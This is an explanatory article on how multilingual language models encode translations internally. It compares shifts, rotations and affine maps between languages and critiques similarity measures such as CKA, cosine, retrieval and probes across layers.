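# How large language models represent the same meaning in different languages, and whether a simple map connects them

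## Three claims about how a model holds the same meaning in two languages

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Most of today's models are trained on many languages at once and can translate between them. The model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called a vector. Researchers compare the vectors of sentences and their translations, such as "the dog is asleep" and "le chien dort", to find out what they have in common. They also ask whether a simple operation, such as adding a fixed vector or rotating the whole space, converts one vector into the other.

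The idea is older than large language models. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) used tables that gave each word a single vector. The vectors for English *one* to *five* and Spanish *uno* to *cinco* had similar geometric arrangements, and the paper proposed learning a matrix from known word pairs and using it to translate other words. Modern models compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs and at every layer, so "dog" no longer has a single English vector, and researchers have to choose which vectors to compare.

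### From text to vectors

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Multilingual BERT, an early model from Google, has 12 layers, and Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, has 16. Each layer computes an update for every token, partly from the vectors of other tokens, and adds it to the token's current vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, which in Llama 3.2 1B is a vector of 2,048 numbers. After the last layer, an output step converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

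A sentence of ten tokens therefore has ten hidden states at each layer, and its translation may have thirteen. To compare the two, a researcher needs one vector per sentence. There are three common ways to get it:

- Take the hidden state of the last token. In a model that works from left to right, this is the only one that depends on the whole sentence.
- Take the mean over all tokens.
- Take a mean that gives later tokens more weight, because they carry more of the context.

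Scores from studies that pool vectors differently are not comparable, because the pooling method changes the results. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) measured how similar translated sentences look in pairs of models. They used CKA, a score from 0 to 1 that compares the arrangement of two sets of vectors regardless of orientation. On one set of sentences, the average score was 0.78 with position-weighted means, 0.72 with plain means, and 0.38 when they compared individual aligned words.

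Some experiments change a model's hidden states while it runs, instead of only measuring them. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another run, and the researcher observes the effect on the output. Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states to shift the output, for instance towards French.

### The claims

"Translation is linear inside language models" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs.

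1. **Same arrangement.** Translations form the same pattern in each language. If English "dog" lies nearer to "cat" than to "house", then French "chien" lies nearer to "chat" than to "maison", at roughly the same distances.
2. **Separate language direction.** The language of a text lies along one direction, or a few, roughly at right angles (orthogonal) to the directions that carry meaning.
3. **Simple map.** A map fitted on some translation pairs carries other items across. Simple maps include a shift (add one fixed vector), a rotation, and an affine map (multiply by a matrix, then shift).

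Each of these claims is about a particular layer. According to *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), each language's hidden states form their own space in the first and last few layers, so a claim that fails there may still hold in the middle layers.

The same-arrangement claim can hold even if "dog" lies far from "chien". *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) ran parallel European Parliament sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French through Llama 3.2 1B and measured the distance from each sentence to the average vector of each language. Most sentences grouped by language. This is good evidence against a layer where language identity has disappeared, but all three languages could still have the same internal arrangement, some distance apart.

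The difficulty with the language direction is what "orthogonal" means. *DePass* (2025) describes a method that splits each hidden state into two parts. It uses the weights of a language classifier to define the language subspace, and counts everything orthogonal to that as the meaning subspace, so the two are orthogonal by definition. The empirical finding is that the meaning part alone still led to words with the right content ("Dutch", "Holland"), largely regardless of the input language.

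Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, measured angles between the vectors that models use for output words, not between hidden states of sentences. They replaced the ordinary inner product of two vectors u and v with uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. This keeps directions in which all words vary a lot from distorting the angles. They tested 28 contrasts, each between two languages, and three non-linguistic concepts such as male versus female. Most contrasts that shared no language were nearly orthogonal, though they concede that this can happen anyway in high-dimensional spaces. The remaining overlaps are more informative because they followed known relationships between languages.

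A simple map counts as evidence only if it works on pairs that were not used to fit it. With vectors of 2,048 numbers, an unrestricted affine map can carry almost any 2,049 English vectors exactly onto 2,049 French ones, even if the pairs have been shuffled. Nonlinear maps have even more freedom. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), which fits maps between different models, uses only affine maps because a nonlinear map could warp each region separately and force a match between incompatible spaces.

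### Splitting a hidden state into parts

An additive model makes the differences between the claims easier to see. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, writes the vector for concept c in language ℓ as

h(c, ℓ) = grand mean + concept(c) + language(ℓ) + interaction(c, ℓ)

The concept part of "dog" is the mean of its vectors over all languages, minus the grand mean. The language part of French is the mean of the vectors for all French words, minus the grand mean. The interaction is the difference between the actual vector for "dog" in French and the one predicted by adding the concept and language parts to the grand mean.

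Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, compute the language part to stop models from answering in the wrong language. For each language, they average the hidden states over parallel sentences, then subtract the mean across languages. Because the sentences have the same content in every language, the subtraction should remove that content.

Each claim constrains different terms:

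- A separate language direction means that the language parts span few dimensions and stand at right angles to the concept parts.
- If a shift is enough, the interaction must be small compared with the gaps between concepts. The difference between a French vector and its English counterpart is then language(French) − language(English), the same for every word.
- The same arrangement means that concept part plus interaction has equal distances in both languages. The interaction may still be large, provided that it turns the whole pattern rigidly.

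If the distances match exactly, some rigid motion (a rotation or reflection, plus a shift) must connect the two patterns. An exact match therefore guarantees a simple map, though not necessarily a shift alone.

Mathewson measured the size of the interaction for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages, using the encoder of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. For isolated words, the concept part accounted for 44.7% of the variance, the language part for 25.7% and the interaction for 29.6%. In a fixed English sentence ("I saw a … near the river."), the language part fell to 3.8% and the concept part rose to 64.4%, while the interaction stayed at 31.8%. A shift would therefore miss a large share of the variance. Some of the interaction may not reflect geometry, since words with two senses, like "bark", also contribute to it. NLLB-200 also learned from translation pairs and receives a tag with the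 language of the input, so the figures may not apply to general-purpose chat models. They also don't show whether the language and concept parts are orthogonal, because the shares add up to 100% whatever the angle between those parts.

### Why a shift can fail

This example uses three words, each represented by a vector of three numbers in English and another in French. The last two columns show the result of adding the average difference between the languages, (0, 0, 3), to each English vector and finding the nearest French vector.

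| Word | English | French | English + (0, 0, 3) | Nearest French word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 3) | (1, 0, 3) | house |
| cat | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 3) | dog |
| house | (−1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 3) | (−1, −1, 3) | cat |

Dog and cat are √2 apart in both languages, and house is √5 from each, so the arrangement is identical. The language offset is also orthogonal to the concepts, which vary only in the first two coordinates. Yet the shift gets all three translations wrong, and it moves the English cat exactly onto the French dog.

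The word-by-word differences show what went wrong. From English to French, dog moves by (−1, 1, 3), cat by (−1, −1, 3) and house by (2, 0, 3). These average to (0, 0, 3), but no word moves by that amount. In the additive model, every word here has an interaction part as long as its concept part. For English dog, the interaction part is (0.5, −0.5, 0) and the concept part is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

A quarter turn before adding the offset fixes this. The turn sends (x, y) to (−y, x), and the offset then moves all three English points onto their translations. Someone who knew only the dog and cat pairs, and knew to look for a turn in the first two coordinates, could work out the map and place house correctly.

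Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, argued that in a truly multilingual space, the difference between the vectors for a sentence and its translation should depend only on the language pair, not on the sentence. They averaged this difference over 5,000 English–German sentence pairs and added the average to the English vectors. This let them find the right German sentence more than half the time in all but the bottom layers.

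*How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2019) then compared a shift with a linear map. Over 30 language pairs, nearest-neighbour search found the right translation 77.6% of the time with raw vectors, 83.8% after a shift that subtracted each language's mean, and 98.3% with a linear map fitted on separate parallel sentences. The linear map removed nearly all the errors, most of which remained after the shift. This does not show that rotation accounts for the improvement, because the map could also stretch and compress the vectors.

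The quarter turn is probably an exaggeration, too. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) compared 88 languages in XLM-R, another multilingual BERT-type model. After they subtracted each language's mean, the differences in layers six to eleven were equivalent to rotations of less than five degrees, or to scalings of less than 1.6 times. But they compared the overall spread of each language's vectors, not individual translations, and two languages can have the same spread even if words with the same meaning are in different places.

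### A map between encodings, or a summary of a computation

So far, "simple map" has meant a map between two encodings of the same content, such as those a model produces when it separately processes an English sentence and its French translation. The phrase can also mean a simple approximation of what the model computes when someone asks it to translate.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, set out the method for this with relations such as "plays the instrument". For "Miles Davis", they took the hidden state s in a middle layer and the final-layer state from which the model predicts "trumpet". They approximated the highly nonlinear layers in between with one affine function, βWs + b, where W is the average derivative of the model's computation over eight examples and β is a constant that corrects for W underestimating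 the size of changes. For 48% of the 47 relations, the approximation gave the same answer as the model for a majority of subjects. A version that only added a fixed vector, which they call "Translation" in the geometric sense, did worse. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the computation to be approximated in the same way, as everything from a chosen layer to the output step.

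Neither kind of map implies the other. A single rotation might connect a model's English and French encodings even if the model takes many nonlinear steps to translate on request. Conversely, an affine shortcut from an English word to a French output doesn't determine where the model encodes French *input*.

The two are easiest to confuse in the case of function vectors. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), computed on prompts that demonstrate a task. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026), a translation prompt lists English words with their French equivalents and ends with a new word, such as "loan", for which the model should produce "prêt". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-J continued 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with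 "tous les jours" when the English–French vector was added.

This vector works more like an instruction than a shift from English to French, although the result looks like such a shift. It wasn't computed as the difference between French and English encodings, and the rest of the model still has to produce the French words.

### From similarity to intervention

Zhou and colleagues group their experiments into correlation, construction and causation, a useful order for the whole subject. Correlation experiments test whether the representations of translated sentences are more alike than those of sentences paired at random. They can show that two patterns match, but they don't provide a map from one to the other. Construction experiments build that map and test it on unseen pairs. Causation experiments use the map in a running model. Zhou and colleagues rotated a hidden state from an English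 model, patched it into a German one, and checked whether the German model's answer changed accordingly.

Identifying a language from the hidden states, either by their distance to a language's cluster or by decoding them into words, supports only the weaker of these claims. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) points out that the two methods can disagree, because a hidden state may be closest to one language's cluster without decoding as that language. Neither method shows whether the model uses the information.

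Patching can test whether a model represents concept and language separately. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) swapped hidden states between translation prompts and were able to change either the concept or the language of the output while leaving the other unchanged. This is much stronger support for treating the two as separate than any angle between vectors.

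Evidence for a weaker claim does not guarantee that a stronger one holds. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, affine maps reproduced the target vectors with less squared error than rotations did, but found the correct translation less often and did worse in patching. Marinov and colleagues found language directions that were stable and nearly orthogonal. Adding them inside the model shifted the odds of the next token, but gave only limited control over the text the model then wrote.

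## How similar translated sentences look inside a model, layer by layer

Most studies of translated sentences begin by computing a similarity score at every layer. The score is usually low in the first layers, rises in the middle and falls again before the output. Researchers often take this to mean that the early and late layers are language-specific and the middle layers are shared. Whether they are right depends partly on which score they use, because each score leaves out different information.

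### The measures

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors x and y and ignores their lengths:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. It becomes misleading when all the vectors have a large component in common. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding a third coordinate of 3 to both raises the cosine to 0.9, although the difference between them is unchanged.

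Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four 24-layer models on English and Finnish. The average cosine similarity between news sentences and their translations rose quickly between layers 4 and 6, stayed high, and dropped sharply after layer 22. But Finnish sentences paired with random English ones followed the same pattern at a lower level. The models' vectors all lay in a small region of the space, a property known as anisotropy.

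Subtracting the mean of all sentences removes this common component. Subtracting each language's own mean also removes the distance between the languages.

Nearest-neighbour retrieval uses cosines only to rank candidates. For each English vector xᵢ, the researcher searches all the French vectors for the closest one and counts how often it is the translation yᵢ:

P@1 = share of sentences i for which cos(xᵢ, yⱼ) is highest at j = i

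A component common to all the vectors raises every candidate's score, so it affects their ranking less than the scores themselves. But retrieval doesn't measure how narrowly the translation outscored the other candidates, and it can fail completely if the French vectors are a rotated copy of the English ones.

CKA gets around this by never comparing an English vector with a French one. Put n English vectors in the rows of a matrix X and their translations in the rows of Y, and subtract from each matrix its own mean row. Then K = XXᵀ is a table with the inner product of every pair of English sentences, and L = YYᵀ is the same table for French. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

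CKA = sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating all the French vectors leaves their inner products unchanged, so CKA cannot detect a rotation. It also ignores uniform scaling and, because of the centring, any shift of a whole language. The dog, cat and house example, in which a shift got every translation wrong, has a CKA of exactly 1.

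Some measures go further and are unaffected by any invertible linear map of the vectors. One, PWCCA (projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis), finds directions in each language along which the translations correlate and averages the correlations. These measures only work with many sentences. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) recount in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that such a measure gives the same result for any vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are sentences.

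Two other measures use only neighbours. Mutual k-NN takes the k nearest English neighbours of an English sentence and the k nearest French neighbours of its translation, and computes the share they have in common. Information imbalance takes the single nearest neighbour in one language and finds its rank in the other. The average rank, multiplied by 2/n, is near 0 for matching neighbourhoods and about 1 for unrelated ones.

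| Measure | What it ignores | Value for unrelated sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Vector length | Near 0 only without a common component |
| Retrieval (P@1) | Margin of victory | 1/n |
| Linear CKA | Shift, rotation and uniform scaling of either language | Above 0, higher for wide models and few sentences |
| Mutual k-NN | Everything except who is near whom | k/(n − 1) |
| Information imbalance | Everything except the nearest neighbour's rank | About 1 |

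### Shuffled pairs, and what they don't control for

These scores mean little without a baseline. In the standard one, the shuffled-pair control, researchers keep the English vectors in order, shuffle the French ones, and compute the score again. Shuffling preserves the shape of both sets and removes only the correspondence between translations. For example, Zhou and colleagues report a CKA of 0.83 between separately trained English and Spanish models, compared with 0.26 after shuffling.

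Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this control into a correction. They shuffle the pairs many times (200 in their synthetic tests), find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the observed score s:

corrected score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

If τ were 0.26, a raw score of 0.83 would become 0.77.

CKA scores need to be compared with a chance level that depends on the model's size. This level grows with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of sentences. For independent random vectors with equal variance in every direction, it is roughly d/(n + d), so unrelated vectors would score about 0.67 with 1,000 sentences and 2,048 dimensions. The chance level for real hidden states is usually lower, because most of their variance lies in far fewer directions.

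Depth separately inflates the score when the score is the maximum over all pairs of layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be above their average. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffle the sentences repeatedly, in the same way for all layers, and take the maximum again after each shuffle.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual k-NN stayed near 0.85. The comparison used images and captions rather than translations, but the same inflation would affect any claim that larger multilingual models are more "universal" because their CKA is higher.

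Comparing layers within a single model is safer because d and n stay the same, but the comparison can still mislead. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* found that covering 95% of the variance in LLaMA3-8B took more directions in the middle layers than in the first and last few. CKA's chance level depends on the number of directions in effective use, so the baseline could itself peak in the middle. The shuffling therefore has to be repeated at every layer.

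Shuffling also doesn't rule out shared tokens as an explanation, since translations often have names and numbers in common and random pairs don't. Leino and Tiedemann checked this with an untrained model, and even there translations had a clearly higher cosine than random pairs. They concluded that the gap in their trained models might come from shared tokens. Their PWCCA scores are much better evidence than the cosine gap, because they were well above those of both the untrained model and the shuffled pairs.

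### When CKA is misleading

Inner products grow with the length of the vectors, so a few very long vectors can determine most of a CKA score. Davari and colleagues work out the extreme case. They take two identical sets of vectors and move part of one set by a distance c in some direction. As c grows, CKA approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of the unmoved part‖² / (mean squared length) × √D

where ρ is the fraction left in place (they start with at most half) and D is the effective number of dimensions. Moving everything except one sentence has the same effect on CKA as moving that sentence alone, because centring removes the difference. With 10,000 sentences, one outlier of typical original length and D = 100, the formula gives about 0.001. The other 9,999 sentences still match perfectly.

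CKA can also overstate similarity. In earlier work, a few dominant data points caused high CKA between the later layers of large networks. In other work, CKA hardly changed when researchers removed low-variance directions, even though classifiers trained on the vectors then did noticeably worse. If meaning depends on such directions, CKA may miss a real difference between languages. A high score, even after shuffling, is therefore evidence that the broad layout of sentences matches, but it provides little information about finer distinctions.

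### The profile in current models

With better controls, similarity still rises and then falls across the layers, though the shape of the curve varies. In Leino and Tiedemann's models, PWCCA over 20,000 sentence pairs rose slowly in the early layers, then rapidly, and stayed near its peak of 0.7 until layer 22. After that it fell only slightly, while the raw cosine dropped sharply. Plausibly, the last layers still contain much of the same information, but with a linear distortion that affects cosine and not PWCCA.

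*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* compared English with Italian, Dutch, Japanese and Korean in LLaMA3-8B and Aya Expanse-8B. Mutual k-NN (k = 5) peaked in the middle layers for these pairs. But in plots of the two directions with the most variance, the Japanese and Korean sentences never fully merged with the English ones, while the Dutch and Italian sentences stayed close to English even in the first and last layers. The amount of sharing in the middle layers therefore varies by language, and related languages also partly share representations in the first and last layers.

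Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same profile in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, using information imbalance as the measure. For English and Polish in OLMo-3-7B, the imbalance was lowest in the middle layers and rose towards the first and last layers.

All three take one vector per sentence. *LinguaMap* (2026) defends averaging over tokens but concedes that the average hides differences between individual tokens.

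An informal blog post, *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, tests whether a sentence is closer to its translation or to another sentence in its own language. The test used eight sentences on different topics, each in eight languages, and four large open models. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, translations were closer from about layer 10 to layer 45. The post concludes that language identity has "almost vanished" in those layers.

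The average figures don't support this very well. The mean cosine was 0.902 for the same content in different languages, 0.891 for different content in the same language, and 0.829 when both differed. Sharing content therefore added 0.073, only slightly more than the 0.062 added by sharing a language. The values are also oddly high for cosines that the author calls centred. Subtracting the mean of all the vectors normally brings the average cosine close to zero, so either the centring worked differently or a few very long vectors dominated the mean. I would also put little weight on the exact layers, because there were only eight topics.

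### Language clusters in every layer

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They used 400,000 European Parliament sentences per language. At every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, at least 96.5% of each language's sentences were closer to that language's mean vector, or centroid, than to any other language's. With TED talks, the lowest figure was 92.1%. At layer 8, in the middle of the model, the parliamentary figures were between 98.4% and 99.7%. The lowest values came from layers 2 and 3, where, on the common account, languages should be well separated.

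The centroid test measures the distance between languages. The other measures don't measure this distance, because CKA first subtracts each language's centroid and the neighbour measures only use neighbours within a language. In the additive model from the previous section, the centroid test detects the language part, while the other measures compare the arrangement formed by the concept part and the interaction. The two results can therefore both be true of the same layer.

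The clusters show that this model's middle layers still contain information about which language a sentence is in. A classifier that Martins and Dunn trained on about 200 languages supports the same conclusion.

But they go too far in the other direction when they conclude that language is the main factor organising the space. Averaging thousands of sentences cancels out most of their content, so the centroids differ mainly by language, and even a small, consistent difference is enough for the test to identify the language. Suppose two languages are centred at +1 and −1 along one direction, and sentences within each language vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 along that direction and each of 2,000 others. The test then identifies the language of more than 99.9% of sentences, although language accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Finding out which factor dominates would require comparing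 each sentence with its own translation, as the blog post did, or splitting the variance, as Mathewson did.

The centroids may also capture more than language. Martins and Dunn tested 70 short strings that could be either Portuguese or Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", along with versions in which a preceding sentence made the language clear. In layer 15, all of them were closest to the French centroid from the parliamentary corpus. None of the strings were French, so something else about them, perhaps their length or style, must have outweighed the language difference.

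### Why both can be true

Doshi and colleagues designed a system in which language clusters and shared arrangement coexist. They generated artificial languages from a tree of rules, where abstract symbols expand step by step into words. Two languages share the upper rules but differ in their lower rules and vocabulary. A sentence and its translation have the same upper tree, which represents their meaning.

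The best possible predictor of the next word in such a language first infers the abstract symbols from the words so far, one level at a time, and then works back down to the next word. The researchers wrote out a theoretical network that performs one of these steps per layer. Its early layers contain language-specific symbols, its middle layers add the shared ones, and its late layers return to language-specific rules. Similarity therefore peaks in the middle layers, but it is never perfect because the network has to keep the lower-level information for its prediction.

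This network stores the two languages in separate, orthogonal coordinates, so the centroid test would identify the language every time at every layer, yet the neighbourhoods match best in the middle layers. Eight-layer transformers trained on the same artificial languages had a similar profile. These results explain how the middle-layer peak could arise, but they are weaker evidence that it arises this way in real models, because the researchers assumed from the start that languages share their upper levels.

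They also distinguish similarity from alignment. Two languages are aligned when the model stores the same information along the same directions for both. To measure alignment, they trained a linear classifier to read a shared symbol from one language's vectors and tested it on the other's. Without mixed-language sentences in the training data, the models arranged the two languages' vectors similarly but developed hardly any alignment, however much data they were trained on. With mixed sentences, alignment appeared, and the amount of data required was inversely proportional to the share of mixing.

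Whether this holds for natural languages is less clear. Leino and Tiedemann varied the share of translated sentence pairs in training from 0% to 5% and found almost no effect on PWCCA. PWCCA is unaffected by linear maps, so it couldn't have detected a difference in alignment. But in their plots, English and Finnish overlapped in the middle layers of the model trained without pairs, more than the results for artificial languages would suggest.

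### Removing what the previous layer already contained

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so at a middle layer the stream still contains much of what earlier layers added, including language-specific details. If the theory is right, removing this earlier material in real models should make translations look more alike.

To test this, Doshi and colleagues define layerwise novelty. For each layer k, they fit an affine map that predicts a token's hidden state h₍ₖ₎ from its hidden state one layer earlier, and keep only the error:

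novelty₍ₖ₎ = h₍ₖ₎ − (h₍ₖ₋₁₎Wₖ + bₖ)

For each layer, they use one map for all tokens, with a penalty on large weights. The map connects two layers of the same model rather than translating between languages. They then average the errors over each sentence and compute information imbalance as before.

In the artificial languages, novelty increased similarity in the earlier half of the network, because the carried-over material was language-specific and the new material was more abstract. It reduced similarity in the later half. By then the carried-over material included the shared content, and the new material consisted of steps towards a word in one particular language.

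The researchers then tested Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B on Europarl sentences. For English-Romanian and English-Polish pairs, novelty had a lower information imbalance than the raw hidden states across most layers. The improvement also appeared in EuroLLM-9B and for German and Finnish, generally at intermediate layers. Subtracting the previous layer's hidden state helped less consistently, so the fitted map matters. The evidence for the reversal in late layers comes mainly from the artificial languages.

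"Novel" here means only what the fitted linear map can't predict from the previous layer, so it excludes anything useful that a layer computes by a linear operation. The next layer also takes in the whole residual stream, not just the novel part, so greater similarity between the novel parts across languages doesn't mean that the model uses a language-free representation.

Information carried over from earlier layers could still explain the clusters in Llama 3.2 1B. A sentence's language is obvious from its first tokens, and that information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. If this explains the clusters, the centroid test should do worse on the novelty of the middle layers than on their raw hidden states, but neither study made that comparison.

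## Language identity as a direction: means, probes and angles

The clusters in Llama 3.2 1B show that the mean hidden states of different languages can stay apart at every layer. Subtracting one language's mean from another's gives a language vector, which points from the first language towards the second. The clusters alone don't show whether this vector is orthogonal to meaning, or whether it is the same for every word.

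### Finding the direction

There are three common ways to extract a language direction:

- The difference of means is the language vector itself, μ_French − μ_English.
- A linear probe is a classifier that gives each language a score w·h + b for a hidden state h and picks the highest. The direction is the weight vector w, or the difference between the weight vectors of two languages.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) computes S⁻¹(μ_French − μ_English), where S is the covariance of hidden states within a language. This gives less weight to directions in which text in the same language varies a lot. For n languages, LDA produces n − 1 axes.

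The difference of means and LDA can give very different directions. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, with an English mean of (0, 0) and a French mean of (1, 0). Within each language, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The difference of means is (1, 0), but LDA gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees away. LDA uses the second coordinate, even though its mean is the same in both languages, because subtracting 0.9 times it from the first cancels much of the variation that makes the languages hard to tell apart. If the hidden states in each language are normally distributed, classifying along the LDA direction instead of the difference of means raises accuracy from 69% to 87%.

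The LDA direction, (1, −0.9), is better than the difference in means, (1, 0), for recognising French, but it is less useful for shifting English vectors to match French ones. Adding (1, 0) to the English vectors gives them the French mean, and adding a multiple of (1, −0.9) cannot.

Probes have the same problem, and their weights also depend on the training procedure. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many weight vectors can separate two languages perfectly. *DePass* takes its language subspace from a classifier's weights, so the part it treats as meaning could still contain some of the difference between the language means.

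All three methods also pick up any other differences between the texts. If the English sample is mostly news and the French sample is mostly recipes, the "language" direction will partly be a topic direction. Using parallel sentences avoids this because the topics are the same in both languages.

### Language means in XLM-R

In 2022, Chang and colleagues studied the role of these means in XLM-R, a model trained to fill in missing words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they computed the mean of up to 262,000 token vectors and the directions in which those vectors varied most. For the median language, these directions spanned a subspace of 335 dimensions, out of the model's 768.

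They then projected hidden states onto a subspace, which discards everything outside it, and measured how well the model still predicted words. Projecting a language's hidden states onto its own subspace made predictions only slightly worse, but projecting them onto another language's subspace made them much worse. Shifting the other subspace to pass through the original language's mean removed most of this harm in the middle layers. The languages therefore use similar directions around different centres, which fits the small differences in spread that the researchers measured.

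Next they added μ_B − μ_A to the hidden states of text in language A, one layer at a time, and measured the share of predicted tokens that belonged to language B's vocabulary. The shift raised this share considerably. Combining it with a projection onto B's subspace raised the share further, to 47%, compared with 10% in the unmodified model. The share from A's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. The projection probably helps because A's hidden states vary a lot along some directions in which B's hardly vary. A shift moves this variation to a new centre but doesn't remove it.

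This is good evidence that the model uses the means to choose which language's words to predict. But the measure only counts vocabulary, so it doesn't show that the new tokens were translations of the old ones.

Chang and colleagues also used LDA to find axes that separate the languages. On the first two axes, languages clustered loosely by family in the middle layers, and more by script in the early layers and the last one. The languages had nearly the same arrangement in layers 5 to 9 when plotted on the axes from layer 8.

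They also found language-neutral axes. Along some, nouns, verbs and adjectives formed separate clusters regardless of language. Others tracked a token's position in the text, but this is a weaker test because XLM-R receives the position as part of its input. Parts of speech aren't in the input, so the model has to infer them and represent them similarly across languages.

These axes were often orthogonal to the language axes. The researchers concede that this may mean little, since they had picked features that were unlikely to correlate, and small subspaces of a large space tend to be orthogonal anyway. Their web texts weren't parallel, so the language axes may partly reflect topics.

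### What probes find in newer models

In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained probes on all 268 layers of six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each probe was trained to identify a sentence's language (English, Spanish, French, German or Chinese) from the hidden state of the sentence's last token. On average, accuracy rose by 76.4 percentage points between layer 0 (the input vectors) and layer 1 (the output of the first transformer block). Kim and Lee conclude that models separate languages almost immediately.

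The jump is probably a side effect of using the last token, whose vector at layer 0 contains no information about the rest of the sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B and OpenMath2-8B, the layer-0 accuracies for the five languages were all multiples of 20% and added up to exactly 100%. We would expect this pattern if every sentence ended in the same token, such as an end marker. The probe would then give the same answer for every sentence, so in each of five training runs it would get one language entirely right and the others entirely wrong.

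The first block is the first place where attention can bring information from other words to the last position. A mean over all tokens would probably reveal the language at layer 0, because French and German sentences use mostly different tokens.

In later layers, average accuracy ranged from 85.5% in GPT-OSS-20B to 96.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, which is hard to reconcile with the overall average of 99.8% that Kim and Lee also give. In five of the models, a small neural network did about as well as the linear probe, so a linear boundary is nearly enough. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, whose linear probes averaged 71.6% for Chinese, compared with 80.1% for its nonlinear probes.

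Kim and Lee also compared the probe weights with each token's output vector. They assigned every token to the language whose weights had the highest cosine similarity with the token's vector, then measured what share of the tokens assigned to each language belonged to it. For Chinese, the share was 16.43% in models trained on a lot of Chinese and 3.90% in English-centred models. For Spanish, French and German, it never exceeded 2%. Kim and Lee take the gap for Chinese as evidence that the training data shapes the geometry.

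There are several problems with this:

- If 16% of a model's tokens are Chinese, then assigning tokens at random would also give a match of 16%. The comparison needs this baseline, because models trained on more Chinese tend to have more Chinese tokens.
- The rule for recognising Spanish, French and German tokens relied on accented letters, so a word like "chien" would not count as French.
- Adding the same vector to all five sets of probe weights changes every cosine, but has no effect on the probe's predictions.

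The matches are therefore weak evidence about how the language directions in hidden states relate to the model's output words.

### Right angles by chance

The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.016, so two random directions are usually within one degree of a right angle and almost always within three. A language direction should therefore be nearly orthogonal to any unrelated direction, including a meaningless one.

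This baseline assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, which isn't true of hidden states. Mathewson estimated how many dimensions the language and concept parts of NLLB-200's vectors effectively occupy. He used the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal axis. For isolated words, the estimates were 13.3 dimensions for the language parts and 38.7 for the concept parts, out of 1,024.

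If random vectors have a participation ratio of P, the standard deviation of their cosines is about 1/√P. For concept parts, this is 0.16, five times what it would be if all 1,024 dimensions were used equally. A cosine of 0.1 between two concept parts would look like real overlap if we assumed equal use, but like chance if we used the 0.16 figure.

A fairer baseline uses the model's own hidden states, for instance the difference between the means of two random groups of sentences in the same language. This baseline could also strengthen the case for orthogonality. If unrelated directions in a model typically have cosines of 0.16, consistent values around 0.02 between language and meaning would be evidence that the model separates them.

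### The causal inner product and language families

Marinov and colleagues correct for this uneven spread by measuring angles with uᵀΣ⁻¹v. They use it as a causal inner product, one in which two concepts are orthogonal whenever one can change without affecting the other. For example, a word can change from English to French without changing from male to female.

The formula is equivalent to "whitening" the output vectors and then taking their ordinary inner product. Whitening multiplies each vector by Σ^(−1/2) so that, across the whole vocabulary, the vectors vary equally in every direction.

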